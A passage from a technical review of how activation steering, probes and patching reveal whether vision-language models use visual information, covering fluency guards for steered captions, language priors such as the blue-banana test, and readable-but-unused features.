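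Repetition is easy to detect by other means. Fluent text on the wrong subject is harder to catch because, as *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out, perplexity measures only how expected the wording is. When Macocco and colleagues gave one model the instruction "Narrate a conflict.", it wrote about a sport played in pairs on roller blades. Similarly, in an image experiment, a model might write a fluent caption about a rabbit in a meadow for a drawing that contains no meadow. The caption would count as a flip and pass the guard, even if the vector had removed most of the model's information about the picture.

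The guard can also reject a real flip, as the "small brown rabbit" example showed. Steering is supposed to produce a caption that is less likely under the unsteered model, so perplexity may rise somewhat even when steering works. Rejecting α = 8 is a reasonable precaution, but a ratio of 1.44 doesn't prove that the text was broken, and the four rabbit captions at that setting may have been good.

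### Which model scored the captions?

Agate doesn't name the model that calculated the perplexities, and the choice could change the guard's result. Suppose the unsteered LLaVA scored the captions with the image as input. It usually calls these drawings ducks, so it would give "rabbit" a low probability, and the ratio would partly measure the flip. The guard would then penalize the captions that the steering is meant to produce.

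A text-only model would probably give "a drawing of a rabbit" and "a drawing of a duck" similar fluency scores. The score would barely drop if steering flipped one to the other, but it would also barely drop for a fluent caption unrelated to the image. If the steered model did the scoring, it might rate its own odd sentences as fluent.

Studies of text models differ on which model should score fluency. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used the unsteered version of the same model. Macocco and colleagues used a separate model, OLMo2-13B, because they didn't know how steering had altered the tested models' probabilities. For bistable images, it is better to have a separate model score the text alone, and to check separately that the caption still fits the picture.

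### When is fluency preserved?

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered models that accept text, audio and images toward emotions such as joy, and report in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* that this didn't harm the models' basic abilities. The joy vector raised perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 5.62 to 8.39, a ratio of about 1.49. That is well beyond Agate's limit and slightly worse than the 1.44 that disqualified the rabbit captions at α = 8. They call the increase moderate and compare it with perplexities above 50 under destructive steering, where the ratio would be at least 8.9.

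But the two ratios measure different things. Agate compares captions the model wrote with and without steering. The WikiText ratio measures how well the model predicts the same ordinary encyclopedia prose with and without steering. A model steered toward joy should predict such prose less well, even if its own sentences remain natural. The other checks are consistent with this explanation. The fluency score given by GPT-5.5, acting as judge, fell by only 0.03, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 16% to 18%, a change within noise.

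The phrase "fluency preserved" can describe a 49% rise in perplexity in one study, while another study sets the limit at 20%. *VISPA* (2026), a text-only study, reports "minimal degradation" for a rise in perplexity from 13.98 to 16.05, a ratio of 1.15. That result would pass Agate's guard. To interpret any of these claims, readers need to know which text was scored, which model scored it and what limit was used.

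### Other ways to guard against broken text

A judge model can also score fluency, and it can recognize a repetitive sentence that would score well on perplexity. Macocco and colleagues compared their judge's fluency scores with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 2, and the two were identical in 1,004 of 1,188 cases. But they told the judge to ignore relevance, so it would still pass a fluent caption about the wrong thing. Judges can also miss other kinds of damage. In a text-only experiment on giving models a persona, *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that declines in fluency or knowledge scores did not predict losses of coherence.

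As with perplexity, the cut-off is a choice. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) used a judge that scored fluency and format together from 0 to 5, and required results to reach 4.5 for one text model and 4.9 for another.

The experimenter can limit the norm of the added vector instead of inspecting the text. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) sets it to between 5% and 50% of the residual stream's average norm. Wang and colleagues use 12% of the residual stream's norm at each layer they steer. This makes strengths easier to compare between layers, but it doesn't guarantee readable text. The *Typhoon* study also requires an average coherence score above 2.5.

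*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) uses norm preservation, which rescales the steered activation to its original length. This prevents oversized activations but can't restore the lost content. In the earlier example, the length-30 push still leaves only 3.2 units of the original h after rescaling.

Eshraghi and colleagues also use a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words the model has already used. This may make the text look better while leaving the activations just as distorted. Other studies reject repetitive output instead. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts at α = 15 and reduces it by one at a time until the repetition stops. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discards a text if it has fewer than five tokens, repeats one token more than 15 times in a row, or has a perplexity above e⁵, about 148.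 These rules catch only severe failures. If a caption's original perplexity was 5, steering could raise it almost 30-fold and the caption could still pass.

The simplest check for repetition is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has six different words out of ten, a ratio of 0.6. Repeating the sentence lowers the ratio to 0.3. Macocco and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between this ratio and judged fluency in their experiments, but they caution that it may be less useful for methods that damage text in subtler ways than repetition.

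**A combined score.** Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, use a benchmark called AxBench, in which a judge gives each text a score from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The combined score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The combined score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A text with full marks for concept and instruction gets 1.5 if its fluency is 1, and 0 if its fluency is 0. "Carrots are carrot" can't score well just by mentioning carrots, and neither can a polished paragraph on another subject. The drawback is that a low score doesn't show what caused it. Captions of the young/old drawings would score zero because they don't mention age, but unreadable captions would also score zero.

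In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measure average judged fluency at 11 steering strengths and use the largest strength that keeps it above a threshold of 0.8, 0.7 or 0.6 of the maximum. This avoids stopping the sweep too early, provided the tested strengths go high enough for fluency to fall below the threshold. Because the threshold applies to the average, a strength can pass even if it breaks a few texts.

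Their results show how a fluency limit narrows the range of possible flips. In text-only models, while fluency stayed above 0.8, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the top 2.5% before steering. But the top 2.5% of a 32,000-token vocabulary, such as Vicuna's, is still 800 tokens. "Young" could easily be among them just before "woman", so this finding doesn't by itself explain why no caption mentioned age.

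### How much fluency does steering cost?

Macocco and colleagues found that in base models, fluency fell sharply whenever steering put a concept into the text, largely because the text became repetitive. In instruction-tuned models, steered texts were mostly indistinguishable from unsteered ones, with fluency close to the maximum of 2 and concept scores barely higher. A steered text can therefore pass a fluency guard because the steering vector had almost no effect.

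This may also explain the young/old result, since LLaVA's language model is instruction-tuned too. The comparison is loose, however, because Macocco and colleagues steered text-only language models, and the details of Agate's captions did change.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two text-only Gemma-2 models. No activation steering method produced stronger expression of the target concept than the main prompting baseline without also causing greater side effects. On the 9-billion-parameter model, one of the methods raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the other measures degraded by an average of 0.12 after normalization.

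Jin and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion for their own method, which trains a network to move each activation in several small steps. For concepts absent from its training, its combined score was 1.015 on the smaller Gemma-2 model, against 0.762 for prompting. On the larger model the lead was small, 1.113 against 1.091. Simple vectors did much worse, with a difference of means scoring 0.178 and an SAE feature 0.151 on the smaller model. Yang and colleagues also tested Jin's method, but they counted losses in areas such as mathematics and safety as well as in fluency, so a method can lead on one measure and not on the other.

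Steering fewer tokens can reduce the damage to fluency. Eshraghi and colleagues applied an SAE vector at a random half of the token positions in Llama-3.1-8B and kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic language that they got from steering every token. In a smaller Gemma model, both perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens they steered.

The loss of fluency also depends on the steering target. Morise steered a text model toward seven kinds of question, and fluency began to fall at lower strengths for questions about causes and evidence than for the rest. Duck-rabbits and young/old drawings could differ in the same way, so a comparison between them at equal α is hard to interpret. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by finding the strength at which each method reaches a chosen coherence score, then comparing how strongly the texts show the desired trait.

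Agate's table allows a rough version of that comparison. Steering toward "rabbit" at α = 4 and toward "young" at α = 16 had almost the same effect on perplexity, with ratios of 1.19 and 1.17. At those settings, 3 of 12 captions named a rabbit and none of 7 mentioned youth. Agate reports that 91.7% of the unsteered duck-rabbit captions, or 11 of 12, named a duck, so at least two of the three rabbit captions were new. At similar perplexity ratios, the two groups therefore differ by only two or three flips.

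## First explanation: the language model overrides what the image encoder supplies

Suppose someone edits a photograph so that a banana looks blue, then asks a vision-language model what color the banana is. The picture supports "blue", but the language model's training text supports "yellow", because writers who mention a banana's color usually call it yellow. Researchers call an expectation learned from text in this way a language prior. If the model answers "yellow", either the vision encoder failed to encode the color or a later stage discarded it.

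Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* that the encoder detects the blue and passes it on, and that the error arises later, when the language model resolves the conflict between the visual evidence and the prior. They call this step arbitration. If they are right, a vector added on the image side can reach the language model intact and still not change the answer. It should flip answers where the prior is weak and fail where the prior is strong.

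Models can give the familiar answer even when the picture contradicts it. Evaluations of this kind go back several years, but many used questions that suggested the wrong answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used neutral wording and still found that models failed at counting when the picture contradicted a well-known fact, such as the number of legs on a chicken. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models keep the same answer after an edit to a classic visual illusion has changed the correct one. It lists five possible causes, including language priors, low image resolution and entangled visual representations. Wrong answers alone can't show which cause is responsible, so the case for an override depends on measurements inside the model.

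### Accurate encoders, inaccurate answers

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) argued earlier, in *Hidden in plain sight*, that the language model is the weak point. They answered the same visual questions in two ways, first by sending the image through the whole model and asking for a letter, and then by reading the encoder's output directly, without a language model. In a matching task, for example, the question marks a point in one image and offers four points in another, and the direct method picks the point whose patch vector is most similar to that of the marked point. The main models connected Vicuna to one of four vision encoders. Training had left the encoders unchanged, so any loss had to occur after them.

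The table gives the accuracies with CLIP.

| Task | Encoder read directly | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match points in two photographs of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge which object is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Match parts that have the same use | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Match art styles | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
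| Find the different object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

In four of the six tasks, replacing the picture with a blank image changed accuracy by less than 2.5 points. The models also chose each of the letters A, B, C and D about as often with a blank image as with a real one. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models inherit the language model's biases.

This bias differs from the one in the banana example, where text about the world makes "yellow" likely. No fact about the world makes "A" the likely match for a point in a photograph. A preference for "A" can decide the answer without overriding any evidence, if no useful evidence reaches that stage. Adjusting the output scores might correct this preference.

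Fu and colleagues then looked for where the failure occurs. Their direct readings remained accurate through the projector and most of the language model, with some drops in its last layer. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt barely helped. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, using 5,000 examples per task and the same number of trainable parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest gain on most tasks. It also reduced the preference for particular letters. In the task of matching points between two photographs, about 49% of the original model's answers would have had to change letter to match the distribution of correct answers. That figure fell to 12% after fine-tuning the language model but was still 50% after fine-tuning the encoder.

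These results show that the language model can learn to use the vectors it receives, but they are weaker evidence that it had been overriding them. The direct method comes with a formula for comparing two patches, whereas the language model has to learn that comparison and then connect it to a letter. A model that never learned the comparison would fail in the same way, even if its expectations never overrode the evidence from the image.

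In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) favor missing training as the explanation. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to identify dog breeds and bird species. Linear probes were 92.1% accurate on the encoder's output and 88.0% on the projector's, but the model's written answers were right only 27.3% of the time. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples involved dog breeds, so the model had little opportunity to learn which vectors go with which names. A probe on the language model's output reached only 30.0%, which suggests that much of the information was no longer easy to read at that stage. In tasks about the position of objects, even the encoder probes were weak, so the gap between encoder and answer doesn't appear in every task.

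### The contest between "blue" and "yellow"

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose cases in which the prior is a specific word. They took 493 images of objects in altered colors from the Visual-Counterfact dataset, which also includes an unaltered version of each image. They tested ten models, including three versions of LLaVA, and the largest model has 72 billion parameters.

For the blue banana, the researchers applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt and, at each layer, compared the highest logit among several spellings of "blue" with the highest among several spellings of "yellow". "Blue" eventually overtook "yellow" in most cases. The average layer at which this happened ranged from 36% of the way through the language model in DeepSeek-Janus to 71% in Qwen2-VL. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was between layers 13 and 14 of 32.

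An early crossover didn't guarantee a correct final ranking. LLaVA-OneVision crossed over at 60% depth and ranked the color shown in the image higher than the expected color for 96% of the pictures. InternVL2 crossed over at a similar depth, 66%, but ranked the shown color higher for only 58%. Larger versions of the weaker models did better. The rate rose to 87% in the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2, and from 75% to 96% between the smallest and largest Qwen2-VL.

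The researchers also tested 727 images in which they reversed the usual sizes of two objects. These results are harder to interpret because the models may have been reacting to keywords in the question. When the researchers changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", agreement with the expected pattern was close to chance, at 48–54%.

In some models, the color measurements are also flawed because the logits at the end of the prompt predict the next token, which may not be the color. For example, a reply may begin "The banana is" before naming the color. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the correct color ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary at that position, so neither model was likely to write it next. InternVL2's 58% also conflicts with its baseline in the steering experiment, where it answered correctly for 83.6% of a random selection of the same images. Many of the cases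 where "blue" had the lower logit were therefore probably answered correctly.

### Do wrong answers start with weaker evidence?

If the encoder caused the errors, the model's activations for the blue banana and the yellow one should be closer together when the model wrongly answers "yellow". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on both versions of a picture and measured the distance between the two hidden states well before the crossover. They divided the average distance for successes by the average for failures. A ratio of 1 means the two versions were, on average, equally far apart in both groups.

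The table gives these ratios and the activation patching results. Each patching result is the number of pictures, out of 100, for which the answer changed from the altered color to the usual one.

| Model | Failures among 493 images | Distance ratio | Flips, all positions replaced | Flips, image tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 59 | 1.01 | 82 | 83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 136 | 1.02 | 60 | 58 |
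| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33 | 1.20 | 78 | 77 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 22 | 1.00 | 68 | 67 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 137 | 1.02 | 82 | 57 |
| BLIP-2 | 32 | 1.09 | not tested | not tested |
| InternVL2-8B | 212 | 0.96 | 63 | 51 |
| InternVL2-26B | 82 | 0.99 | 72 | 72 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56 | 0.81 | 73 | 73 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 39 | 0.96 | 84 | 84 |

Most ratios are close to 1. The clearest exception that suggests an encoding problem is LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the two pictures were 20% farther apart for successes than for failures (p = 0.002). Its 13-billion-parameter version shows the opposite pattern. Four of the models had only 22 to 39 failures each, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

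The distance between two activations is also a crude measure of evidence. Two activations might differ by 3 in one dimension and 4 in another, for a distance of 5. If later layers use only the first dimension to name the color, the useful difference is 3. Another pair could differ by 5 in the second dimension alone, which gives the same distance but no useful difference.

The researchers therefore also trained linear probes. At 10% of the language model's depth, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.86 in all seven of the smaller models, and their average confidence was nearly the same for successes and failures (0.653 and 0.650 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). The probes are better evidence than the distances, though the researchers concede that probes trained on particular color labels would be a more targeted test. A probe could succeed by detecting that a picture has unusual colors without identifying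 which color replaced the usual one.

Across the seven smaller models, the success rate had a rank correlation of ρ = 0.847 with the gap between the two logits in the final layer, but only 0.198 with encoding strength. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues treat this as evidence that arbitration decides the outcome. However, they define success as a positive gap in the final layer. A model with a larger average gap will usually have a positive gap on more pictures, so the high correlation is close to guaranteed. The low correlation for encoding strength is more informative, but it is calculated from raw distances in models whose activations differ greatly in scale, and seven models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

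Comparing individual pictures avoids some of these difficulties. Across 3,451 combinations of model and picture, encoding strength predicted success with an AUROC of 0.528, barely better than guessing. The size of the difference between the blue and yellow bananas, measured this way, is therefore almost useless for predicting which answer the model will give.

### Replacing the blue banana's activations

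To test cause and effect, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched activations from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run at a layer near the crossover. Replacing the activations at every position flipped the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 60–84% of all cases, and in 79–94% of those in which the model had answered "blue" before patching. Replacing only the activations at the last position flipped 0–1% of answers.

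Replacing the residual stream at every position has a large effect by design. The remaining layers then receive the same input as in the yellow-banana run, so they must produce the same next word. The flip rate therefore measures how often the model writes "blue" for one picture and "yellow" for the other. It would be about the same at any layer, so it can't show that the chosen layer has a special role in the decision.

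In most models, replacing only the image tokens caused nearly as many flips as replacing everything, while replacing only the text tokens caused almost none. So beyond the tested layers, the language model was still reading the color from the image positions. Qwen2-VL-7B kept only 57 of its 82 flips when the researchers replaced the image tokens alone, which suggests that some of the color information had already moved to the text tokens.

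Whether last-token patching fails also depends on the layer. The published examples for LLaVA-1.5 use layer 12, just before the average crossover, where the last position may still contain little information about the color. After the final layer, that position alone determines the next word, so replacing its activation there would necessarily reproduce the other run's prediction. Patching one position can therefore work in these models at a late enough layer.

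Across 900 patched runs, no answer changed toward the altered color. The paper takes this as evidence that the intervention can push an answer only toward the prior. But every inserted activation came from an ordinary picture, such as the yellow banana, so "yellow" was both the expected answer and the correct description of the inserted image. Nothing in the experiment pushed toward "blue". Inserting the image tokens of a green banana would separate the two possibilities, because the answer would be "green" if it follows the inserted picture and "yellow" if it follows the prior.

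### Steering answers toward the image

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by steering three of the models. Using 200 of the image pairs, they subtracted the mean activation for ordinary pictures from the mean for altered ones and added the difference at every position of one language-model layer. They compared this with an SAE method that strengthens 50 features associated with altered pictures and weakens 50 associated with ordinary ones. The table shows the best layer for each method on the remaining 293 pictures.

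| Model | Accuracy without steering | Mean difference | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0% | +1.4 points (6 corrected, 2 spoiled) | +2.0 points (6 corrected, none spoiled) |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6% | +3.4 points (16 corrected, 6 spoiled) | +3.8 points (14 corrected, 3 spoiled) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4% | +3.4 points (11 corrected, 1 spoiled) | +2.0 points (8 corrected, 2 spoiled) |

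The largest gain, 3.8 points, is a net gain of 11 correct answers. InternVL2 had about 48 wrong answers before steering. The SAE method corrected fewer than a third of them, left the rest unchanged, and made three correct answers wrong. In LLaVA-1.5, each method corrected only 6 of about 41 wrong answers. These are the best results across the five layers and several steering strengths tested, so they probably overstate what the same settings would achieve on new pictures.

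The steering vector also averages over objects that the dataset shows in many colors, so it can't represent blue in particular. At best, it might represent unusual coloring in general, or increase the influence of the image on the answer. The small gains are compatible with arbitration, but they don't show that the vector affected a contest between "blue" and "yellow". Steering worked better before the crossover than near it. In InternVL2, the gain from the mean-difference vector fell from 3.4 points at layer 3 to zero at layer 19.

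### Blurring the part of the picture that matters

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, changed the images instead of the activations. For a question such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", Zhang used an object detector to locate the spoon, then blurred that part of the image. If the model uses that part to answer, the blur should change its predictions.

Zhang measures the change with the Visual Sensitivity Index:

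VSI = Σ p(token | original image) × log( p(token | original image) / p(token | blurred image) )

The sum runs over possible next tokens, and a value of zero means that the blur had no effect. Zhang classes a result below 0.05 as insensitive. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 80% and that of "no" rises by the same amount, the VSI is about 0.037, which counts as insensitive. A fall to 75% gives 0.072, which is above the threshold.

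Across six models and three sets of questions, between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive. In one model, blurring the entire image left only 6% of samples insensitive, so that model does respond to images in general. Samples that were insensitive in one model tended to be insensitive in the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models.

Zhang then selected 83 pictures for which the VSI was low in Qwen3-VL. Linear probes on each model's encoder distinguished the blurred pictures from the originals with 72–79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Blurring changed the most probable token for only 2–11% of the same pictures. Zhang concludes that the encoder represents the blur but the language model doesn't pass the information on to the answer.

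However, a model can detect blur and have no reason to change its answer. A blurred spoon may still be recognizable as a spoon, in which case "yes" remains correct. The probe learned to recognize blur, but the question wasn't about blur. Zhang subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy to obtain gaps of 0.66 to 0.71, but these two quantities needn't match even in a perfect model.

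The choice of pictures also affects the result. Zhang chose pictures for which the blur had little effect on Qwen3-VL's output, so a low rate of changed answers was likely for that model, though less so for the other five. The same probes were 86–91% accurate on comparison pictures with a high VSI, so the insensitive pictures had a weaker signal at the encoder too. Part of the difference in behavior may have started there.

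The error rates are also a reason not to treat insensitivity as a failure. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on only 10.5% of the fifth of samples with the lowest VSI. On MMVP, which tests visual details, its error rate was 15% for the least sensitive fifth and 25% for the most sensitive fifth.

Zhang didn't run a fine-tuning experiment and acknowledges that the study doesn't locate the failure within the language model. The study provides good evidence that many answers barely depend on fine detail in the relevant region, but it doesn't show whether a language prior is the reason.

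### Sophon: failures without a familiar answer

Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, tested models on pictures where ordinary knowledge doesn't help. Each picture contains a set of blue points and a set of red points that differ by a single shift, rotation or change of scale. A typical question asks which way the red points should move to line up with the blue ones. The benchmark contains no recognizable objects, so "left" isn't the likely answer before seeing the picture, as "yellow" is for a banana.

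Four open-weight models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 47–52%, roughly chance. Untrained people scored 84–94% on most question types, and three much stronger proprietary models scored 77–83%. The questions can therefore be answered from the pictures, and not every vision-language model shares the small models' weakness.

Linear probes on the vision encoders identified the direction with 83–85% accuracy. Inside the four language models, probes at the position that produces the answer distinguished left from right with 80–86% accuracy, even at the last layer. Yet the models' written answers were split at random between the correct direction and its opposite. When a model answered wrongly, the correct word was always among its ten most probable tokens, and was usually the second.

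Gazak and colleagues also gave LLaVA-NeXT the coordinates of the points as text. On the simplest pictures, with points arranged along a line, its accuracy rose from 47% to 89% for questions about alignment and from 41% to 85% for questions about direction. The language model could make the required comparison using the text coordinates but failed to do so using the image tokens.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples with LoRA, which learns a small adjustment to the existing weights. Accuracy rose by 25 to 35 points. Most of the improvement came from the language model, and the accuracy of probes on the encoder changed by less than one point.

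The researchers then divided the language model into its earlier layers and its last few layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, which has 28 layers, the split falls between layers 22 and 23. Training only the earlier layers recovered 96–102% of the gain from training the whole language model, while training only the last layers recovered between −3% and 17%. With only the earlier layers trained, accuracy reached 82.5–86.1% in three of the four models. Qwen2.5-VL did better with the last layers frozen (70.8%) than with every layer trained (64.6%). Removing the learned adjustment to the earlier layers from fully trained models returned accuracy to 52–55%, whereas removing the adjustment to the vision encoder changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

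The repair was limited. Qwen2.5-VL remained at chance on rotation questions after training on another 1,000 examples, all about rotation. Encoder probes were also much weaker for rotation, at 57–78%, so the encoder may contribute to those errors. Training on pictures with x–y axes transferred poorly to pictures with polar axes, although training on polar axes transferred well to x–y axes. New colors reduced accuracy by 11 to 30 points in three of the models.

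Sophon supports the claim that a stage after the encoder limits the answer, but it fits poorly with the claim that a language prior overrides the visual information. World knowledge gave the models no reason to prefer the wrong direction, and they mostly favored neither direction. Some did repeat a fixed answer, as when Qwen2.5-VL wrote "counterclockwise" for all 200 rotation questions in one test. That resembles the preference for certain letters that Fu and colleagues found. Training the last layers hardly helped, and the earlier layers had to change how they prepared the visual information. This is also hard to reconcile with a prior that overrides the visual information near the output.

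### Readable information and usable information

The argument for an override assumes that information available to a probe is also available to the language model. Sophon gives a direct reason to doubt this. The probes could tell left from right using the same residual stream that feeds the last layers, but those layers didn't learn to use this information from 1,000 training examples. The probe's direction, which separated left from right, was also 81–88° from the output direction, which raises the logit of "left" relative to "right". At 81°, only about 16% of a push along the probe's direction points along the output direction. Later layers can still convert the first direction into the second, as they did in the successfully trained models, but a high probe score doesn't show that they will.

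*Seeing but Not Believing* found that deeper layers often attend to the region containing the evidence even when the answer is wrong. Attention brings in information from that region's image tokens, but the information may not be in a form that affects which word the model chooses.

Researchers also disagree about how much visual information survives inside the language model. Fu and colleagues found little decline before the last layer, but *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the information needed to separate objects from their surroundings builds up over the first two-thirds of the layers and then drops steeply. The late drop could mean that the model loses this information, or that it has already copied the information elsewhere and no longer uses it at the image positions.

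*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests why models might not use information that probes can read. Models performed much better on things with names than on things without them, even when probes found enough information for both. Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. The language model may have trouble using information about a shape that has no name. This explanation doesn't require a competing expectation from text, and it can't apply directly to words as common as "young" and "old".

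The patching results also limit the override account. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the expected color beat the color in the picture in only 33 of 493 cases, and replacing the whole set of image tokens with those of a different picture flipped 77 of 100 answers. A steering vector makes a much more limited change. It adds one direction and leaves the rest of the original image in place, including details that still support the original answer. Steering can therefore fail to flip an answer even if the language model usually follows the image.

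For the drawings of the young or old woman, the captions favor neither age, so the override explanation must also specify which expectation overrides the image. The strongest candidate is a tendency to describe women without mentioning age. Running Agate's prompts with a blank image would measure that tendency and show whether the forced choice between "young" and "old" depends on the drawing at all.

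## Second explanation: the feature can be read but the model does not use it

A linear probe or an SAE can find a direction that closely tracks a concept even though later layers compute their answer from other directions. Steering along that direction changes the probe's result but not the answer. Agate's steering vector may therefore not have given the language model any evidence for "young" or "old", whereas the override explanation assumes that it did and that the model then discounted it. If so, a failed flip may be due to the vector and not be evidence of an obstacle at a later stage.

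### Two directions at right angles

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for pictures of young women and −1 for pictures of old women. The second varies from picture to picture regardless of age. The rest of the model uses only the second number, and the logit for "young" minus the logit for "old" is twice that number.

The best direction for classifying the two ages is (1, 0), which separates them perfectly. The direction that changes the model's answer is (0, 1). For a drawing with the activation (−1, −0.5), "old" leads by 1. Adding 4 × (1, 0) gives (3, −0.5), which a probe confidently classifies as "young", but "old" still leads by 1. Adding (0, 1) instead gives (−1, 0.5), so "young" leads by 1 while the probe still classifies the drawing as "old".

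This imaginary model would judge age very badly. A more realistic one might use a cue that does track age, but noisily. Suppose both numbers are, on average, 1 higher for young women, but within each age group the first has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second, which the model uses, has a standard deviation of 1. If the two vary independently, the best linear classifier weights each number by the class difference divided by the variance, which gives (100, 1). A push of length 4 in that direction raises the second number by only 0.04. The difference of class means, (1, 1), is a worse detector but a much better steering vector, because a push of length 4 in that direction raises the second number by 2.83, about 70 times as much.

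Shafran and Geva found a milder version of this in four text-only language models. They measured each direction's capacity, which is how much a small step in that direction changes the output. Most of the sensitivity lay in a few dozen directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Directions from linear probes had 38% more capacity than random directions, while differences of means had 90% more. They then trained probes that could use only the 128 most influential directions. These probes detected concepts with 90.4% accuracy instead of 93.8%, but their median steering scores were 17% to 118% higher, depending on the model. The ordinary probes had therefore relied partly on directions that carry information but have little effect on the output.

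### "Encoded but disconnected"

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tested whether three vision-language models had encoded the correct answer when they gave a wrong one. The main test was POPE's adversarial set, in which questions about absent objects name things that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Zhang applied the logit lens at the last text position for 200 wrong answers from each model, and counted the correct answer as encoded if the correct word was the top prediction in any layer of a chosen middle range. By this measure, LLaVA-1.5-7B had encoded the correct answer in 74.5% of its errors, Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 91.0% and InternVL3-8B in 68.5%.

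Zhang sorts the errors into three kinds. In a prior override, the model gives the answer it generally favors. In the other two kinds, it gives the answer it doesn't favor. Such an error is encoded-but-disconnected if the correct answer ranked first in at least one middle layer, and a perception failure if it ranked first in none.

| Model | Favored answer | Prior override | Encoded but disconnected | Perception failure |
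|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Yes | 52 | 148 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 158 | 18 | 24 |
| InternVL3-8B | No | 84 | 16 | 100 |

These labels depend heavily on which answer Zhang considers favored. LLaVA and Qwen made much the same mistake, wrongly answering "no" 148 and 158 times, but LLaVA's errors count as disconnected and Qwen's as overrides. The labels also depend on the range of layers. In a later run with a different range, InternVL3's perception failures fell from 100 to 55, and its encoded-but-disconnected errors rose from 16 to 56.

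A more serious weakness in the measure of encoding is that middle layers could score well by favoring "yes" for every picture, without encoding anything about the object. LLaVA's results fit this pattern. A middle layer ranked the correct answer first in all 148 errors where that answer was "yes", but the overall rate of 74.5% implies only about one such case among the 52 errors where the correct answer was "no". Zhang reports a similar split for the other models, although the table doesn't fully match it, since 18 of Qwen's 42 wrong "yes" answers count as encoded.

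Zhang used activation patching to test whether the encoded answer influences the output. Zhang copied the residual stream at one layer and one position from a question the model had answered correctly into its run on a question it had answered wrongly, then checked whether the wrong answer became correct. The positions tested were the first token, the last image token and the last text token. None of 50 answers flipped in LLaVA and none of 44 in Qwen. In InternVL3, the most effective combination of layer and position flipped one of 50.

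Zhang concludes that the answer found in the middle layers has no causal role in the final choice, but the choice of donors makes the evidence for this much weaker. To avoid copying the right answer across, Zhang used only donors whose correct answer differed from the recipient's. These questions have only two answers, so if the model wrongly answered "no", the donor must be a question to which it correctly answered "no". The donor's activations therefore favor the answer the model already gives, and a flip to "yes" would be surprising even at a layer that fully determined the answer. A better test would be to copy activations from a "no" question into a "yes" question that the model answers correctly, and check whether the answer changes to "no".

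Zhang also patched individual attention heads, the separate units within a layer that each gather information from other positions. In LLaVA, patching the most effective head flipped one of 32 answers. For Qwen, the main text reports no flips in 12,600 runs, but an appendix reports one flip in 50 pairs for one combination. The run count also doesn't match the stated numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs, which multiply to 100,800.

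**The exception in InternVL3.** One head stood out. Patching head 2 in layer 20 at the last text position flipped 13 of 50 answers, and 16 of 50 in a new sample. With the new sample, Zhang also tried several substitutes:

| Intervention | Answers flipped, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Donor's activation at layer 20, head 2 | 16 |
| Random vector of the same length | 7 |
| All zeros | 5 |
| Head 2 in layer 19 | 3 |
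| Head 3 in layer 20 | 0 |

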